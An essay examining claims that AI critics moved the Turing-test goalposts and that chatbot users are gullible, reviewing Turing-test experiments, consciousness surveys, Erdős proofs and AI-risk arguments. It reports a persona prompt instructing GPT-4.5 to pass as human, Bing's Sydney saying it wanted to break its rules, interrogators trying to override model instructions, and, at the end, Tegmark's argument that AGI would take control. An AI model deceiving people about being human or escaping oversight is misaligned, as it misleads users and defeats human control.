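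The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. He writes that anyone who wants to establish that AI is intelligent must first say what intelligence is and how to tell whether something has it. Separating these two problems helps to distinguish honest changes of standard from evasive ones, because a person can give up a test without changing what they mean by intelligence.

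### Who redefined general intelligence?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a long version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer the goalpost charge by arguing that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion only by weakening what AGI has always meant. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 formally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and Ben Goertzel, who in 2014 emphasised open-ended learning over performance on tasks chosen in advance. They say current LLMs fall short of these standards because the models lack lasting goals of their own, respond inconsistently when the wording of a prompt changes, and rely on people to set up their tasks and correct the results.

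Both definitions were in print years before any chatbot passed a controlled Turing test, so critics who cite them now have not invented a new standard. To show that LLMs meet these definitions, one would need evidence that the models cope reliably with unfamiliar situations, which a high score on familiar tasks doesn't provide.

But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use an argument that those definitions don't support. They say that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so behaviour alone is no evidence of whether a system has the core components of general intelligence. Their older example is a set of experiments in which pigeons learned to tell photographs showing people from photographs without them, including photographs they had never seen. Yet Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves describe Legg and Hutter as defining intelligence by what an agent can achieve. If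 that is the original standard, a requirement about inner processes adds to it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues give a newer, more useful example, in which researchers asked people and LLMs to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while LLMs gave confident answers even when explicitly told the evidence was uncertain. They present this as proof that different processes can produce matching answers. But it is also a difference in behaviour, which a test could measure and a better model might remove, so it bears on the original standard of reliability too.

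Their treatment of the Turing test itself is weak. They use Eugene Goostman to show that programs pass by exploiting gullible amateurs, but they don't address GPT-4.5's much stronger results. They also object to defining AGI by economically useful work, but cite modest economic gains from AI as evidence against general intelligence. These positions are compatible if poor returns are a sign of unreliability, but poor returns can have many other causes.

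Philosophers at Daily Nous argued that Chen and colleagues had shifted their own definition. Daniel Story pointed out that their article starts from the common idea of a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. When critics object that some of these tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement anthropocentric. They argue that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replied that such an alien might well be intelligent but wouldn't satisfy the definition, which was about human tasks from the start.

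Will Conner thought that Chen and colleagues had also dealt too quickly with the objection that general intelligence requires agency, the capacity to form new goals and pursue them. They admit that LLMs don't do this as humans do, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when someone asks. They also say that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, with no loss of intelligence. Conner replied that Hawking had a body and goals of his own all his life. The oracle and the alien may show that something can be intelligent without agency or a body, but *general* intelligence might require more. Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, called the article "pretty good and convincing".

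P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, finds fault with the question itself. He says Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to AGI, a term that people often use for superintelligence and that brings to mind the androids of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. He also describes a change in vocabulary opposite to the AI effect. In the 1990s people did not call neural networks AI, but marketing later spread the label to every kind of machine learning. People then needed a new term, AGI, for the more ambitious idea that "AI" once conveyed. If he is right, part of the apparent rise in the standard is only a change of name.

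Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, and so answers the question in Nature with yes in one sense and no in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. Critics can only raise a standard if there is a single scale to raise it on, so a critic who asked about conversation in 2014 and about reliability in 2026 may have asked about two different things.

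### Earlier versions of the charge

Three years before the Nature article, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023) that LLMs had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared LLMs to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. Earlier AI systems did one job, such as playing chess or recommending treatment for infections, whereas the new models could take on almost any task a user described in words.

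Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig gave four reasons why others were reluctant to agree: healthy doubts about the tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep something special for humans or living things, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the first concerns the evidence, and the other three explain why someone might resist it. Belkin makes a similar point when he tells Johnson that AI challenges "human exceptionalism", as Copernicus and Darwin did. Critics may well have such motives, but their arguments could still be sound.

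In a more useful part of their essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticism. An empirical critic says that a certain method won't work, and loses the argument if a system built by that method passes a well-constructed test. A prescriptive critic says that, besides passing, the system must work in a particular way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism because they think the test should be sufficient, and they say people should amend it if it isn't.

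By this rule, Vannacci and Maudlin are both prescriptive critics. But the rule also permits much of what people call moving the goalposts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against confusing fluency with intelligence, and they note that older chatbots occasionally fooled judges by changing the subject. They also accept that passing a law exam doesn't qualify an LLM to be a lawyer, because developers may have tuned it to that type of question. Someone who drops the Turing test because it rewards fluent evasion is following their advice to amend a test that has turned out to be insufficient.

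In a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how people move the goalposts for AI. In his account, they considered chess the summit of human strategic insight until Deep Blue won, then said they had always known it would. They called Go a far deeper game until AlphaGo won, and then wanted AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aaronson linked this habit to what he called "Justaism", the practice of dismissing an LLM as "just a" next-word predictor or giant autocomplete.

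He named nobody who had said these things about chess and then about Go. He did better on mathematics, because he had bet his friend Ernie Davis $100 that AI would reach the olympiad milestone by 2026. The bet tied the standard to a named person and a date. Two years later, Chen and colleagues listed olympiad gold among the things that LLMs had already done, and sceptics were discussing harder mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount correct AI proofs of open problems because the models mainly searched for and recombined known techniques. This resembles the complaint that Deep Blue relied on brute force. Showing that they moved the goalposts would require evidence that they had earlier said such proofs would impress them.

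Aaronson made a falsifiable prediction that within years, AI built on current methods would match or beat the best humans at any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from. He excluded contests designed specifically to tell humans from machines, including the Turing test. Although he is among the sharpest in accusing critics of moving the goalposts, his view of this test isn't far from theirs. He considers Turing's game one of the most important thought experiments in history, but he concedes that imitation is generally not what people want from AI in practice. He also remembers Goostman as a silly chatbot whose makers or promoters wrongly claimed a pass.

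### What named critics said before and after

The accusation of moving the goalposts applies only to someone who accepted the Turing test as a standard for intelligence, saw a machine pass it, and then rejected it. The table compares what some prominent people said before 2022 with what they said after chatbots began to do well. A dash marks a missing statement.

| Person | Before 2022 | 2024 to 2026 | Change |
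|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford | 1995: passing the Turing test is not a sensible goal for AI | — | Unknown |
| Gary Marcus | 2014: Goostman's success shows how easy it is to fool people | 2025: the test measures gullibility, and the bar was low; 2026: AGI requires flexibility and reliability (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Little, on this test |
| Melanie Mitchell | — | 2024: educated opinion has not accepted that a machine has passed (Rapaport, citing her) | Unknown |
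| Douglas Hofstadter | 1979: a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent | 2025: LLMs do things very much like thinking | Towards the machines |
| William Rapaport | 2000: a machine will pass, partly because people treat what they talk to as human | 2026: LLMs may not be intelligent, but it matters more whether people take them to be | Little |

Hayes and Ford provide the clearest evidence against the charge that critics moved the goalposts. Nearly thirty years before GPT-4 passed a two-party test, they wrote that passing was "not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". Marcus quoted the line in 2025 and said he fully agreed. Critics who share this view today may be wrong, but they did not invent the objection after a machine passed.

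Marcus invites the accusation of moving the goalposts more than most critics, because he gives two replies at once. He said in 2025 that the bar was "artificially low" and that nobody had shown a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. This sounds like a demand for a harder test to readers who think the matter is settled. But the first reply is almost irrelevant, because he added that he still wouldn't care very much if the bar were higher, since the test measures gullibility.

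Gary Marcus had given both replies before. In The New Yorker in 2014, he contrasted untrained judges with people who understood how such a program worked, for whom he said the illusion was fleeting. He also proposed a test of comprehension to replace Turing's, and in 2025 he was still asking for someone to run it.

Marcus's standard is stricter than Turing's. In 1952 Turing said that the judges "should not be expert about machines", a remark that both Rapaport and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quote. Requiring specialist judges therefore changes Turing's conditions. But Marcus had never agreed to those conditions, so he is disagreeing with Turing rather than changing his own standard.

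Rapaport cites a 2024 Science article by Mitchell, a computer scientist, to support his statement that "general educated opinion" has not yet accepted that a machine has passed the test. That statement is about other people's opinions, so it doesn't show what Mitchell herself would accept as a pass or whether she used to accept something else.

Hofstadter held a standard that a machine later met, although it was chess and not the Turing test. He changed his mind about LLMs in 2023, and by 2025 he was saying, in an interview that Rapaport quotes, that they "are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way". If he had mainly wanted to protect human uniqueness, he could have discounted LLMs as other critics had discounted Deep Blue.

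Rapaport comes closest to having changed his standard. In 2000 he predicted that a machine would eventually pass a Turing test, and in 2026 he doubts that LLMs are intelligent. But one of his reasons for the prediction was that people tend to treat whatever they interact with as human, so he allowed from the beginning that a pass might reveal more about the judges than about the machine.

He now distinguishes between credulous and incredulous judges. Credulous judges have a friendly conversation and don't notice, or don't care, that the replies come from a machine. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for the features of intelligence that machines still lack. He thinks LLMs have won over credulous judges but generally not incredulous ones. He also thinks there is no single Turing test, only a variety of similar ones. If so, two people can disagree about whether a machine has passed without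 either of them having changed their standard.

Other critics have changed their forecasts but kept their standards. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, admits that GPT-3 refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. He still holds that the main purpose of human language is to express and perceive intentions, and that nobody had designed GPT-3 to do that. He added that nobody was using it to answer email or write legal briefs. This evidence soon went out of date, but the view of language it was supposed to support doesn't depend on it. Pinker didn't move a goalpost by admitting a bad forecast, though he would if he now said that email had never mattered.

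A commenter on Leiter Reports who works in computer vision similarly admitted that AI systems had done things he would once have assumed required human intelligence. He still expected LLMs to be incapable of real extrapolation, but because he had already been wrong, he no longer trusted his predictions and was reluctant to say that the systems were definitely not intelligent. His loss of certainty distinguishes him from someone who simply moved the goalposts.

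Evidence about a few critics cannot clear them all of moving the goalposts. Some readers of Leiter Reports proposed standards that look like new obstacles. One suggested comparing a machine only with a human who uses the same amount of energy and space. Another said that someone could reasonably set the bar at peak human intelligence, which would exclude nearly everyone. The charge would fit if either reader had once accepted the Turing test, but neither said so. Among the named critics, there is no documented case of anyone endorsing the test and then dropping it after a machine passed.

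### A person, a field or the public?

The charge of moving the goalposts is still persuasive, because something has clearly changed since the 1990s. The dispute is confusing partly because "critics" can mean a particular person, the prominent voices in a field, or the public. A person who abandons a standard after an unwelcome result owes an explanation. A field's standard can change without anyone abandoning their own, if the people who accepted the old one fall silent and those who never accepted it get more attention. The public makes no commitment to a standard, and people may get used to machines that would once have amazed them.

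The field did change its standard, but it began long before LLMs passed the test. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, traces the term AGI to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's chess victory. The term caught on in the 2000s, as researchers moved from imitation to tests of competence across many areas. Legg and Hutter's definition dates from the same period. Chess may have prompted this change, but GPT-4.5's success cannot have, because it came a quarter of a century later.

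Researchers also never agreed about the test as closely as the charge of moving the goalposts implies. Scientific American calls the Turing test the primary benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950, while Marcus says that few people in AI take it seriously. Both could be partly right if the test had a far greater reputation among journalists and their readers than among researchers. Someone who knew it only from the news would have heard for decades that it was the great challenge, and then, when a machine passed, would have heard experts say that it had never mattered. This would look like a retreat even if the experts hadn't changed their minds. In a typical response of this kind, *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), roboticists at Brown University grant that LLMs have by many measures passed the test and can write the sonnets Turing asked for, then ask whether this makes them intelligent.

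Companies have their own standards, and both camps accuse them of distorting the debate. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that weaker definitions of AGI have spread alongside commercial incentives. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders ask for too much, such as perfect reliability, because they are thinking of profit. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel will still have to judge what counts as "most" work.

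Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article begins with a friend's suggestion that most people from 1995, if they could see today's AI, would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. Rapaport similarly thinks that a time-traveller from the distant past would almost certainly take an LLM to be intelligent. Béchard adds that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news, but Marcus remembers X filling up with posts about it, so the public was not entirely indifferent.

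This is plausible but impressionistic. Neither writer offers a 1990s survey that asked people what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent. The public may also have moved in two directions. People expect more of a chatbot than they did in 2014, but Rapaport observes that they also ask LLMs for advice, accept the answers at face value and treat the LLMs as human experts. He thinks most people no longer find the idea of a thinking machine contradictory, as many did in 1950. Turing predicted such a change, which makes it easier for a machine to count as intelligent.

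The evidence best supports the view that public expectations changed, and that the field was already changing well before the machines passed. It does not support the claim that individual critics changed their standards, at least not those who have said the most about the Turing test. It is fair to ask Marcus what would persuade him, but not to hold him to a standard that other people committed to.

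## Were the people who were impressed by chatbots fooled?

Most of the named critics kept their standards, but they may still be wrong that other people are easily fooled. Since 2023, interrogators have given thousands of verdicts, many with reasons, and these support part of the gullibility charge. Interrogators mostly judged style and personality, which are poor guides to intelligence. But fluent text alone did not convince them, and surveys find that far fewer people believe chatbots are conscious than the headlines suggest.

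### Where the charge comes from

Marcus supported his remark that the Turing test measures gullibility by arguing, in the same post, that ELIZA, Goostman and GPT-4.5 with its persona all exploit a human tendency to overestimate the intelligence of a system that copies human mannerisms. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already named this problem the "gullibility gap" in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019). They argued that people evolved among other people, whose words come from beliefs and desires, so they explain a talking machine's words in the same way.

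The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave a fuller account in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper is about the energy that large models use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Its best-known passage introduced a term sceptics still use, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random), for a model that stitches together pieces of its training text "without any reference to meaning".

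If the model supplies no meaning, any meaning in its text must come from the reader. Bender and colleagues argue that when two people talk, each forms a picture of what the other knows and is trying to communicate. Readers habitually do the same with text from a model, and find it coherent even though nobody was trying to tell them anything.

This account makes one claim about models and another about readers, and the two need separate evidence. A user may read far too much into a chatbot's reply even if the chatbot represents some of what the words mean. Evidence that people over-interpret replies therefore doesn't prove that the model is a parrot.

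### Mistaking a machine for a person, or for a mind

The word "gullible" covers two errors. People can mistake a machine for a person, or they can know it is a machine and still credit it with a mind it doesn't have.

A Turing test detects only whether an interrogator mistakes a machine for a person. An interrogator who picks GPT-4.5 as the human presumably believes that it has a mind, but only because they think it is a person, and they lose that reason when they learn it is a machine. Experimenters can also check whether the interrogator picked correctly, which nobody can yet do for a claim about consciousness.

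In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, he even sought legal representation for it. In the transcripts he released, LaMDA claimed to be aware of its existence and to feel happy or sad at times. Few if any experts agreed with him, and Google ended his employment. Lemoine always knew that LaMDA was a machine, so he didn't make the mistake a Turing test checks for, which is taking a machine for a person. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* uses his case to show that technical expertise doesn't prevent people from confusing fluency with consciousness.

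His questions may have produced the answers that impressed him. Early in the published conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* attributes the claims of consciousness to leading questions like this, which steered the model into replying as a human would. The science writer Janelle Shane made the same point in 2022 by interviewing GPT-3 about its life as a squirrel, and it answered as readily as LaMDA had.

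Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that he knew the chatbot was not sentient, though accounts of people taken in by chatbots often include him alongside Lemoine. In February 2023 he spent about two hours with the chatbot, which was part of Microsoft's search engine Bing and called itself Sydney. After he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow self", Sydney wrote that it wanted to break its rules and be alive. It later declared its love for him and told him he was unhappily married. He worried about the influence such text might have on people.

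Roose made neither error. His conversation with Sydney shook him even though he knew it was a machine, much as a film can frighten people who know it is a film. A reader who concluded from his transcript that Sydney really was in love would have been fooled.

### How interrogators made up their minds

ELIZA's win rate of 23% in the 2025 experiments is the most obvious evidence of credulity. Jones and Bergen concede that some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive, but when they read the conversations, they found that many had chosen ELIZA as the human because it did not fit their idea of an AI. One interrogator mentioned its sarcasm, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". They were reasoning from their experience of modern chatbots, which are excessively polite. They were wrong, but they had not fallen for the illusion of sympathy that troubled Weizenbaum.

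Inattention can't explain GPT-4.5's success either, because guessing pulls win rates towards 50% and can't push them above it. Suppose that everyone who paid attention spotted ELIZA and everyone else guessed. Guessers are wrong half the time, so ELIZA's 23% win rate would mean that 46% of interrogators were guessing. If the same share guessed in the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, they would account for 23 points of its 73% win rate. The other 50 points would have to come from the attentive 54%, who would have picked GPT-4.5 over the real person about 93% of the time.

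The interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had imagined, in only 12% of games. They asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the games, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%. When they explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned the witness's language, such as a typo, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many interrogators said they could just tell. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* quotes one, whose witness A was GPT-4.5, as explaining that "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes".

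These figures support Marcus's view that the test doesn't measure intelligence. You can tell very little about how well someone reasons from whether they type like a student. Jones and Bergen don't really dispute this, since they think the test may measure humanlikeness instead. They suggest interrogators no longer see logic and arithmetic as signs of a human being because computers have become so good at both. Ignorance was a better sign, and interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when their reason was that the human didn't know something any AI should know.

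*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* prints the full persona prompt. The model must not have, or pretend to have, "expansive world knowledge", must leave out full stops and apostrophes, and must keep most replies under five words. Replies that short give an interrogator little to find fault with.

Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in a three-party test the machine must seem more human than a real person. But if interrogators decide mainly by slang and typos, a machine told to use them can beat a person who writes carefully. Winning shows that the machine better fits interrogators' expectations of how a human writes, and those expectations may be shallow.

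But shallow expectations don't make the system's performance trivial. The same group of interrogators met ELIZA and GPT-4.5, so their credulity alone cannot explain why ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4.5 won 73%. GPT-4.5 had to stay in character through unscripted questions, which ELIZA could not have done with any prompt. A successful deception needs both a credulous judge and a competent deceiver, so evidence that the interrogators were credulous doesn't show that the system was incompetent.

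Knowledge of LLMs made no consistent difference to accuracy across the studies. If gullibility were the main cause of the mistakes, better-informed people should have done much better. Paid Prolific workers who rated AI as more intelligent were less accurate, which does directly fit the charge of gullibility. But the students showed no such pattern, and with so many survey questions to compare, one result of this size could easily be chance.

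Interrogators may also have relied on outdated clues. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that questions about humour and human experiences were among the most common in successful games. By 2025, questions about human experiences were among the least effective. The comparison is loose because the studies had different participants and models, but Jones and Bergen plausibly suggest that models can easily imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because training text is full of them. The interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions had the most success, perhaps because fewer people have written about how to respond to such messages.

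In 2023, interrogators became more accurate as they played more games, and so did the Prolific workers in 2025, even without feedback between rounds. Much of what looks like gullibility may be inexperience with a new kind of conversation.

### Did ELIZA beat ChatGPT?

Marcus wrote that, on a close reading of the 2025 paper, ChatGPT "straight from the box" loses to ELIZA when it has no persona. The machines competed only against people, so this can only mean that ELIZA had the higher win rate.

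GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, winning 21% of its games to ELIZA's 23%, but the difference was nowhere near statistically significant. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36%, and it scored higher than ELIZA with both the students and the Prolific workers.

However, GPT-4.5's lead over ELIZA was not statistically significant in either group. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports p-values of 0.218 for the students and 0.061 for the workers. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Each test used only one group's games, and combining the two results by a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.03. This suggests that GPT-4.5 was somewhat better than ELIZA, though Jones and Bergen had not planned such a test.

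The phrase "straight from the box" is also misleading. Even without a persona, the model had instructions to pass as human, whereas ChatGPT as most people use it would have said it was an AI.

GPT-4o's tie with ELIZA is still awkward for anyone who treats the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can write working programs and summarise a legal judgment, whereas ELIZA swaps pronouns, and a test on which they tie doesn't measure that difference in ability.

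The tie is almost as hard to reconcile with the charge of gullibility. If people took anything fluent to be human, GPT-4o should have easily beaten ELIZA, which was far less fluent. Instead, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be a machine in about four games out of five. They had apparently learned to associate polished, helpful prose with machines.

### How many people think chatbots have minds?

The Turing tests can't show how many people believe a machine has a mind when they know it is a machine, so that part of the charge depends on surveys. The best-known figure comes from Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming (2024), who surveyed 300 people in the United States. In announcing their result, the University of Waterloo said that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. Colombatto said that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

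The scale ran from 1, for "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, for "clearly has conscious experiences", and anyone who chose 2 or more counted towards the two-thirds. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used the scale again with 410 Americans in July and August 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1, down from 67% about a year earlier, and the median answer was 6. Two small samples can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the belief was spreading.

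*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports on a Polish survey of 1,736 people that also used a scale from 1 to 100. In it, 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. This figure has the same weakness as the two-thirds figure, because it groups people who were nearly certain that ChatGPT is conscious with people who thought it barely possible.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Asked how likely it was that any AI system then had subjective experience, the median member of the public said 5% and the median researcher said 1%. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in both groups gave high probabilities.

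When people are asked more directly, a substantial minority do say that sentient AI already exists. About 20% of American adults said so in a 2025 survey by Scott and colleagues, cited in *AI and Consciousness* (2026).

Other surveys ask about impressions rather than beliefs. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveys people in more than 70 countries, reports in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This figure combines two different experiences, and a person can have either without believing that the machine is conscious. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American users of LLMs, and 11% said that the model seemed to express sadness, which text can do even if nobody is sad.

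The same centre found that 23% of those users said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on information from an LLM. This is a more ordinary kind of misplaced trust. They had overestimated the LLM's reliability, which people can do without believing anything about its feelings.

People seem to judge a chatbot's competence separately from its capacity to feel. On average, Colombatto and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT at 59 out of 100 for capacities such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for states such as happiness and fear. They also answered questions about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took its advice slightly less often.

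Some of the cues that suggest a mind are easy to produce deliberately. In a CIP survey of 1,024 people, reported by Zarinah Agnew, 58.3% found spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity at least somewhat convincing as a sign of consciousness in an AI. The persona prompt for GPT-4.5 included an instruction to ask the other person questions. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier study in which an AI's expressions of emotion and reflections on its own thinking affected people's judgements more than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

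The University of Waterloo also reported that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious. Exposure may reduce people's scepticism, or people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy using it more. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading as few as three answers led people to attribute more mental capacity to these systems, so exposure probably explains at least part of the link.

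It is harder to tell whether any of these people are mistaken than whether an interrogator picked the wrong witness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that experts widely agree either that current chatbots aren't conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive, and it leaves open which attributions are rational and which are delusional. Being certain that ChatGPT suffers goes well beyond the evidence, but answering 6 out of 100 does not, and people who gave such low answers make up much of the majority in the headlines.

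### People who fail the Turing test

Judges also make the opposite error of taking a real person for a machine. This is called the confederate effect, after the "confederates", the human participants in the Loebner Prize contests. At the 2003 contest at the University of Surrey, a man and a woman took part as confederates, and each was rated "definitely a machine" by two judges.

Judges often mistake people for machines. Players of AI21's public game failed to recognise 27% of the people they met, and interrogators in the 2023 and 2024 experiments failed to recognise about a third. In a three-party test, every interrogator who chose GPT-4.5 as the human also judged a real person to be the machine.

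The cues interrogators relied on can be unreliable. In one game against ELIZA, the real human was apparently unpleasant, and the interrogator judged ELIZA to be the human with 87% confidence, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". Other interrogators had taken rudeness as a sign of a human, picking ELIZA because they thought no AI would be so rude.

If interrogators were simply too ready to take text as human, they would seldom mistake a real person for a machine. They often do, which suggests that they can't tell the two apart well, a separate problem from being too trusting. Being more suspicious would not fix this, because they would reject more people as well as more machines.

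### Proofs that a program can check

The main reply to the gullibility charge is that much of the evidence for machine competence no longer depends on anyone's impressions. Mathematics is the clearest case, because software can check a proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the prover writes each step in a formal language. A small program then verifies that the step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and neither charm nor a change of subject can affect the result.

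An early example came in January 2026. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Nat Sothanaphan explained in ordinary mathematical language a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle had produced in Lean. The problem, one of many Paul Erdős left, asks when one product of factorials divides another. The factorial of a number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. A human operator ran the two systems, but the correctness of the proof doesn't depend on his or anyone else's opinion of them.

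Olympiad results depend more on human judgement, because people usually mark the proofs. But markers award points for valid steps, which leaves much less room for charm than a casual conversation does. The gold-medal performance that Chen and colleagues cited in *Nature* is therefore a different kind of evidence from GPT-4.5's win rate.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must still decide whether that statement captures the original question. Erdős had worded problem 728 loosely, so mathematicians first had to work out what he meant. Lean also can't check whether a result is new, which was the problem with the four Erdős solutions that were already in the literature. And a single success doesn't show how often the same system fails.

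With those limits, a checked proof is strong evidence of competence in mathematics. It also counts against one reading of "stochastic parrot", because a model that only stitched phrases together haphazardly would be very unlikely to produce a long proof in which every step holds. The description is also dated because developers now train models with feedback on their answers, not only on patterns in existing text. A checked proof does not refute Bender and colleagues' claim that a model has no intention to communicate, because a proof can be valid without anyone meaning anything by it.

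Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that such proofs mainly recombine known techniques. That complaint is about how the systems succeed, and it doesn't depend on whether an interrogator is gullible.

None of this vindicates people who were impressed for bad reasons. Someone who decided after five minutes of small talk that GPT-4.5 could do original mathematics had almost no evidence for it, whatever later systems proved. A proof also doesn't show whether its author has a mind. Lean would accept the same steps from a mathematician, a language model or a look-up table that contained them, so the mathematics doesn't help decide whether Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA.

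## How were the accusations used to support warnings about AI risk?

People who warn about AI have used both accusations, though someone can believe that critics keep moving the goalposts, or that chatbot users are gullible, and still think AI is harmless. Some argued that a public that shrugs off each test a machine passes will also shrug off signs of danger. Others, including critics who think the Turing test is worthless, argued that gullible users are themselves a danger. The simplest warnings relied on neither accusation and treated the passed test itself as alarming.

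### Two warnings from one test

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), more than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Marcus. Another signatory, Yoshua Bengio, had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks.

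Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post of April 2023, wrote that machines had passed "a critical threshold" because they could now converse with people and pretend to be human. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines can now pass for human in conversation.
2. People can misuse this ability for political ends, especially by spreading disinformation.
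3. Increasingly powerful AI could concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries, which would endanger democracy, global security and competitive markets.
4. Since ChatGPT arrived, competition has pushed companies to hurry, and laws take time to pass.
5. Developers should therefore slow down while governments work out how to regulate the most powerful systems.

The tests bear mainly on whether machines can pass for human. When Bengio wrote, Jones and Bergen had not yet published their first test of GPT-4, and the evidence did not yet support his claim in May, reported by Fortune (2023), that the latest models already passed. But his argument doesn't require machines to fool people 50% of the time. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts can do a lot of damage by fooling only a third of the targets, who, unlike interrogators, aren't looking for a machine. The tests therefore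 show more than his argument needs on this point. They don't show that a machine that passes for a person can also change people's minds, and they have no bearing on competition between companies.

Bengio also treated the passing of the Turing test as a measure of how fast AI was advancing. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. One well-informed person's surprise is some evidence that the field was moving faster than experts had assumed, though it doesn't show where the field was going.

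He kept this argument, made in 2023, separate from the fear that AI will escape human control, and it does not depend on that fear. He thought that nobody could rule out dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future, but that such long-term risks were harder to predict than manipulation. He pointed out that the letter did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, which "would be technically wrong". He thought the likely danger was people using these tools maliciously or carelessly. By September 2024 his public worries had widened, and *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) described him as one of a dozen leading scientists sounding the alarm.

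Loss of control was the whole point for Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute. In May 2024 he compared AI that can pass the Turing test with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi built in Chicago in 1942. The first atomic bomb exploded three years later. On this comparison, a passed Turing test is a sign that AI beyond human control is near. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) covers a talk that November in which he gave more of his reasoning. Together the two statements amount to this:

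1. Machines have arguably passed the Turing test.
2. A pass means that AGI may be close, as Fermi's reactor meant that the bomb was close.
3. AGI would be smarter than people, and there is no evidence that they could control it.
4. It would therefore take control and make people irrelevant.
5. Nobody should build AGI, and developers should make "tool AI" for particular problems, such as curing diseases.

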